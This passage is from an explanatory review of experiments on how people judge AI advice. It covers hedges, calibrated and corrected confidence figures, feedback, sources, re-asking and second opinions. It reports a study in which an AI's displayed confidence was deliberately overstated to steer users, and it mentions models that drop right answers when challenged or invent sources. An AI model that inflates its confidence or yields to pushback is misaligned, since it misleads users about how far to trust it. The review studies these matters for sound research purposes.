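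People who saw some hedges did better than the group that saw none, even on answers without hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers, and checking could then reveal mistakes. More people reported searching the internet when an answer had a first-person hedge (34%) than when it did not (23%). The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, so this explanation is tentative.

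Even people who saw first-person hedges did no better than those who had no AI answers, 93% of whom searched the internet. The AI was an unusually poor adviser, right only half the time. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which is a disadvantage for its developer.

### Hedges that fall in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues tested how people respond when hedges do carry information. They showed each of 210 people one of five versions of recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they added a hedge whenever the model's reported uncertainty passed a threshold.

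| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 |
| Message describing the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ordinary message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 |

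Describing the piece improved discernment because people could compare the description with the instruction. It did not change how confident the AI seemed. Perfectly targeted hedges improved discernment further, to about the level of people who could see the board. No developer could build this version, because it requires knowing in advance which moves are wrong.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not improve on descriptions alone. About 69% of the hedges were attached to wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so placing hedges at random would have done almost as well. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. The hedges appear to have lowered general trust and perhaps discernment, although the differences from descriptions alone could have been due to chance.

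The reworded explanations that Steyvers and colleagues studied worked better, probably because the models' internal confidence was a better guide to accuracy in that study. The puzzle also gave people fewer ways to respond to a hedge than the medical questions did. They could say they would ask the AI to explain itself, but they could not look up the answer.

Not every display of uncertainty encourages checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on the relations within an answer and on the whole answer. Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors, so they raised general trust. Marks on relations did not increase agreement, but they led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches. Users may have treated these marks as a substitute for checking, whereas the opposite seems to have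 happened with the medical questions.

### Should displayed confidence match accuracy?

Some systems display a percentage beside each prediction. Calibrating it sounds like an obvious improvement, but people may not read a correct percentage correctly. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, drew on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks. In this theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

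w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The researchers used γ = 0.71 for Americans, and at that value a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. They therefore adjusted the calibrated figures in the opposite direction so that people would perceive roughly the right probability.

Participants saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, or saw predictions about whether borrowers would repay and said how likely they were to approve the loans. Calibration alone did not make decisions follow the predictions closely. Adding the correction produced a stronger correlation between predictions and decisions than any other display, including the uncalibrated one. Participants' reported trust in the model stayed about the same.

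The correction made people respond more fully to the percentages, which should help if the percentages have resolution. But the experiment mainly measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, and it did not establish that people became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. It also found no sign of lower general trust.

### The case for overstating confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argued that exaggerating an AI's confidence can help people who make too little use of good advice. Their participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income level. They answered first, then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and people changed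 their response only about half the time.

The researchers used these data to predict how people would react to different confidence levels. They then looked for the values of α and β that would lead to the best final answers in the formula

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

Here |A| is the log odds of the original confidence. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves confidence unchanged, while a β of 1 raises the minimum confidence from 50% to 73%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends.

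In new experiments with about 50 people per task, the exaggerated confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. Among British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task. The combined gain across American and British participants was unlikely to be due to chance.

The benefit makes sense given how accurate the advice was. People working alone identified 64% of the paintings correctly, and the AI identified 90%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost any increase in general trust would help. For sarcasm, where people scored 73% and the AI 78%, the AI would be right in only about 57% of disagreements. The gains were indeed larger on the tasks where the AI was more accurate.

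Exaggeration adds no information about which answers are wrong, so someone who already follows too many wrong answers would do worse with it. In the medical experiment, people followed two thirds of the wrong answers when there were no hedges. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, who might have more to lose by giving up their own answers.

They also gave participants no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people's reactions would stay the same. But people can learn to discount overstated confidence, as Li and Steyvers' participants did within 50 rounds. A developer might then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. Giving people feedback on their own overconfidence, as in *Are You Really Sure?*, can also make them more willing to accept good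 advice, without misleading them.

### When resolution matters more than accuracy

If people know how to interpret an adviser's confidence, resolution (how well that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones) can be worth more than extra accuracy. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that resolution is the key to calibrating trust in AI.

Li and Steyvers worked out how resolution affects the accuracy of a person and an AI together. The person follows the AI when its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise gives their own answer. Let a be the AI's accuracy and p the person's. Let m be the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the cut-off, and n the share of its wrong ones. If the person's accuracy does not depend on whether the AI is right, then

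joint accuracy = a(1 − m) + p[am + (1 − a)n]

Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and an AI 70%, and the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.80. In Li and Steyvers' model, the best confidence cut-off leaves 22% of the AI's right answers and 66% of its wrong ones below it. Out of 100 questions, the person follows the AI on 65 and gets 55 right. They answer the other 35 alone and get about 23 right, for a total of 78. With an AI that is right 75% of the time but always equally confident, the person does best by following every answer, which gets 75 right.

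The advantage depends on how good the resolution is. If the first AI's AUC were only 0.65, about the same as for GPT-4.1's percentages on the full set of puzzle moves, the same calculation would give 73, and the more accurate AI would be the better choice. To reach these totals, a person would also have to know the best cut-off and always apply it, which few participants in experiments on advice have managed.

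## Can trust be corrected when the adviser always sounds equally sure?

Feedback can teach people how often an adviser is right even if it always sounds equally sure, and that may be enough to correct their general trust in it. But its tone can't help them tell which of its answers are wrong. For that they need another clue, such as the topic, a source they can check or a second opinion. Several of these clues help, but all of them can mislead, and people often fail to use the good ones.

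### What feedback can still teach

In Li and Steyvers' learning model, a person converts stated confidence c into perceived accuracy using the sum b + w·log(c/(1 − c)), where b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to confidence. If the adviser says "95%" every time, the logarithm is always 2.94, so the sum doesn't depend on whether the answer is right or wrong. Feedback can still raise or lower the sum for all answers together. In the simple version of the model, with an adviser who is right 70% of the time, it should settle near 0.85, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 70% for every answer.

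People could reach 0.85 in different ways. One person might ignore confidence (b = 0.85, w = 0), while another decides that the adviser exaggerates (b = −1.18, w = 0.69). Both read "95%" as 70%, and feedback gives neither a reason to change. If an update then makes the adviser say "60%" for the first time, the first person will expect it to be right 70% of the time, and the second only 29%. Long experience with an adviser that always sounds equally sure therefore prepares people poorly for the point when it starts to hedge.

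Learning the adviser's overall accuracy can still help. The table shows how many of 100 questions a person gets right with an adviser who is right on 70. In the last column, a clue splits the questions into two halves, and the adviser is right 90% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. The person follows the adviser only on the first half. The person's own accuracy is the same on both halves.

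| Person's own accuracy | Ignores the adviser | Always follows | Follows only on the adviser's strong half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 60% | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| 70% | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| 90% | 90 | 70 | 90 |

If an adviser always sounds equally sure but is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the other half, someone who is right 60% of the time alone can score 70% by always following the adviser. They can't do better without a clue to which half a question belongs to. Informative confidence would provide that clue and raise their score to 75%. So would the question's topic if, for instance, the adviser is strong on history and weak on law. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone gains 10 points just by learning to stop following the adviser, without having to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The clue helps most when the person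 is exactly as accurate as the adviser is overall, and doesn't help someone who is right 50% or 90% of the time.

### The nearest experiments

In two experiments, advisers sounded almost equally sure each time they gave advice. Sah and colleagues invented advisers who each kept their confidence within a narrow range, and Jones and colleagues' third experiment used one-line hints that always had the same wording. In both experiments, people who received feedback relied more on an adviser that had been right.

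Neither experiment could show that feedback helps people tell good advice from bad, because each adviser was either always right or always wrong while people were learning about it. What people learned could also hurt them later. In the last stage of Sah and colleagues' first study, every adviser was right, so people who had learned to distrust theirs discounted good estimates. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the last hint was always false, so an adviser's good record left people worse off.

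A direct test would mix right and wrong answers from an adviser whose wording never changes, give people feedback after each answer, and count separately how often they follow the right answers and the wrong ones. No published experiment seems to combine these features, though one may exist. The rest of the evidence concerns clues that people could use instead of tone.

### Topic and difficulty

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* defines a user's mental model of an AI system as a rule that separates the inputs the user trusts the system to solve from those the user does not. The rule does not use the system's stated confidence, so a constant tone does not prevent users from learning it.

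In tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, expert trivia players learned to judge AI teammates mainly by their recent accuracy. In one part of the game, the AI teammates could answer questions on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game, but they had to decide before hearing the next question, so they couldn't go by how sure it sounded. They also muted up to 30% more on topics where the AI systems did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. By the researchers' estimate, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and these eight captured 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight. In 73% of cases, though, teams muted after the ideal moment had passed.

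These were experienced competitors who saw results within seconds. An ordinary user has to build up a record for each topic separately, which takes longer when the adviser's accuracy differs little between topics. If the adviser is right 90% of the time on one topic and 50% on another, a person needs about nine checked answers on each for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. If the figures are 80% and 60%, it takes about 40 on each. Knowing which topics to trust the adviser on still doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones within a topic.

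Difficulty is a more convenient sign, since people can judge it without any record, but it is only partly reliable. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks for AI agents, 76% of the tasks that people predicted would be hard were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people predicted would be easy. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asked language models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, human experts' ratings of difficulty were a better guide to a model's accuracy than the model's own ratings, but most users are not experts in the subject they are asking about.

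A clue based on difficulty may also help less than the table suggests, because people tend to struggle with the same questions as the adviser. Suppose the person who is right 60% of the time overall is right 70% of the time on the adviser's strong half and 50% on its weak half. Out of 100 questions, following the adviser on the strong half then gives 45 right answers and working alone on the weak half gives 25, for a total of 70, which is no better than always following the adviser.

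### Judging one answer by another

People also extrapolate from the successes and failures they happen to see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples. In each, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Participants left their estimates unchanged for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. A statistical model trained on their responses predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

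The researchers then used that statistical model to score eight language models on how well their results matched what people would expect. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 out of 1, when right and wrong answers counted equally. When mistakes counted so heavily that a person should rely only on answers with at least a 99% chance of being right, it came last, with 0.379, behind the small model Alpaca, with 0.392. These differences are slight and the models are now old, but a more capable model can do worse in use if its successes lead people to trust it with problems it can't solve. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second can answer everything the first can, but a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably also give it single-variable ones, which it will get wrong.

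Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, traced such mistakes to people's own sense of difficulty. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people, who got 67% right, and to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected the two to be related. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chances of solving it by about 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by about 3.2. They also lost more faith in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

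Feedback only partly corrected people's trust in the AI. In a further experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. The problems were of two kinds, marked by colour. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI, which would succeed 72% of the time. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, only 55% of participants were following that policy by the end, and 34% were giving every problem to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% followed the policy and 15% gave every problem to the AI.

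This experiment tested whether people can learn to tell when someone else would do better than the AI. It did not test whether they can pick out the AI's mistakes, because the AI was equally accurate on both colours. Many people could not learn to tell, even with a visible clue and 30 rounds of each kind. They also never saw how the option they rejected would have done, which limited what they could learn.

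Baffling mistakes can damage general trust in an adviser even when its advice is usually good. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot, though parents had rated most of its answers as highly useful. Some useless answers were understandable, such as advice on where to fit a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Advice on baby food in reply to the same question would be baffling. After seeing the more baffling kind of error, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable kind.

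A later experiment did not find that failures on easy tasks reduce reliance more than failures on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each one it drew correctly. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only a cent or two more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could have been due to chance.

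Those bids varied only weakly with the tool's record. Someone who went by the record alone would value a chance with a tool that succeeds 90% of the time at 45 cents, and a chance with one that succeeds half the time at 25 cents. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have been doubting their own skill. An average bid also can't show whether people bid less on the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, as discernment would require.

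Teaching people the pattern directly has had mixed results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that people who learned a language model's failure patterns became better at anticipating its errors, but the combined accuracy of person and model did not improve. One possible reason, shown in the first row of the table, is that knowing where an adviser is weak does not help someone who is just as weak there. The researchers also found that automatic methods for discovering failure patterns need to improve.

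Explanations can make people feel they understand a model without helping them predict it much better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### When people's own knowledge misleads them

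People who know something about a subject can judge an answer by its content, whatever its tone. Jones and colleagues' participants did this when they were confident in their own first answer, but hardly at all when they were unsure. Judging by content therefore tends to help least where people most need advice, and on some questions it misleads them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. An invented AI system called Theta answered half of the eight correctly.

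When Theta gave only a one-line answer, people agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. Most people already found its wrong answers plausible. The higher agreement with wrong answers is a result of which questions were chosen, not a general rule, but the same applies when people ask a chatbot about a common misconception.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues also tested whether explanations and sources helped. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation from ChatGPT, some with three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, and some with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves and never told them which answers were right. The table's d′ values and overall accuracy are calculated from the published percentages.

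| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | 52% |

Explanations mostly raised general trust, so people followed more right answers and more wrong ones. The researchers did not report the difference between those two increases as reliable. Sources improved discernment, with people following more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers most of the way back up. Even the group with sources alone barely beat the 50% that someone would have scored by copying Theta every time.

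Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link and only 45 did so every time they could. When people clicked, they followed 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. When they had sources but didn't click, they followed right and wrong answers about equally often (75% and 76%). People spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked and one minute when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

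Links can make an answer seem more credible even if no one opens them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible, and sources raised people's confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong. The links in this study were unusually good, since all of them were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements, and a medical case study by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT invented sources. Bad sources waste the extra minute readers take to open them, and may increase trust in a wrong answer among readers who don't.

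An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting itself, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, figures that put the share at about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. That is an improvement, but 70% is still high for mistakes that a reader could catch with simple arithmetic.

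Contradictions are of limited use because they are rare. The other nine wrong explanations contained none. The experiment also couldn't show whether contradictions help people tell right explanations from wrong ones. No explanation for a right answer contained one, so nobody knows whether a small slip would make people reject a sound explanation. The researchers also didn't insert the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

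### Asking the same question again

An adviser that always sounds equally sure may still change its answer when asked again. Suppose an adviser answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Asked the same questions in a fresh conversation, it repeats 95% of its right answers but only 60% of its wrong ones. Its first answers are right 79% of the time when it repeats them and 23% of the time when it changes them. If a person who is right 60% of the time alone follows the repeated answers and uses their own judgment on the rest, they would score about 76 out of 100.

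There is little evidence that people can use this clue. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they each worked through three questions with ChatGPT. Some noticed changes and followed them up. One participant, trying to work out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, saw ChatGPT change the date of the car's debut from 2008 to 2006. The participant then asked about individual facts in three more rounds and got the question right.

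Most follow-up questions helped less. Participants answered the same questions again, this time with suggested follow-ups such as asking ChatGPT for sources or telling it that it was wrong. Their final answers stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three. In two of those three, ChatGPT's answer had also changed from wrong to right. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for feeling surer was hearing the same answer several times.

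It is risky to infer that a stable answer is correct, because a mistake that comes from a widespread misconception may be just as stable as a correct fact. A changed answer can also mislead. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models often changed their answers when users challenged them, so a user who objects to a right answer may get a wrong one instead. Asking again in a new conversation, without hinting at the expected answer, avoids that problem but does not reveal stable mistakes.

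### A second adviser

Consulting a different adviser can expose mistakes that the first one would repeat. If two advisers are each right on 70 of 100 two-option questions and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 58 questions and be right on 49 of those. When they agree, they are therefore right 84% of the time, however sure either sounds. The person who is right 60% of the time alone would get about 74 questions right by following the advisers when they agree and deciding the other 42 alone.

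Most of that advantage depends on the advisers' mistakes being independent. If the two advisers share 20 of their 30 mistakes, an answer they agree on is right only 75% of the time, and the person's score drops to 72. Two chatbots that run on the same underlying model could easily share more mistakes than that, in which case a second opinion would reassure the person but add very little information.

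People may also give a second opinion too much weight when it supports their own. When one of the two AI systems in Gor and colleagues' tournaments repeated a team's wrong first answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in their first judgment. The systems' disagreement should have prompted teams to reconsider, but they seem to have treated the system that agreed with them as confirmation.

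### Confidence displayed beside the answer

A developer can keep the adviser's wording and show a confidence figure next to each answer. The figure helps only if it has resolution, meaning that answers with different figures differ in how often they are correct.

Even an informative display may not help. Cohen and colleagues showed some participants the AI's probability for each possible answer. On the logic questions, these participants accepted 55% of the AI's right answers and corrected 35% of its wrong ones. If anything, they were slightly more doubtful than participants who saw only the AI's answer, and they were no more accurate.

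On the visual puzzles, people did not use all the information in the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the same people using the display themselves and 60% for the AI alone. The gain came from overruling fewer of the AI's right answers, as the rule accepted 95% of them and people had accepted 76%.

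The rule would have corrected 31% of the AI's errors, somewhat fewer than people did. The researchers calculated its results afterwards from existing answers, and nobody used it during the experiment. People who knew that software would settle the easy cases might put either more or less thought into the remaining ones.
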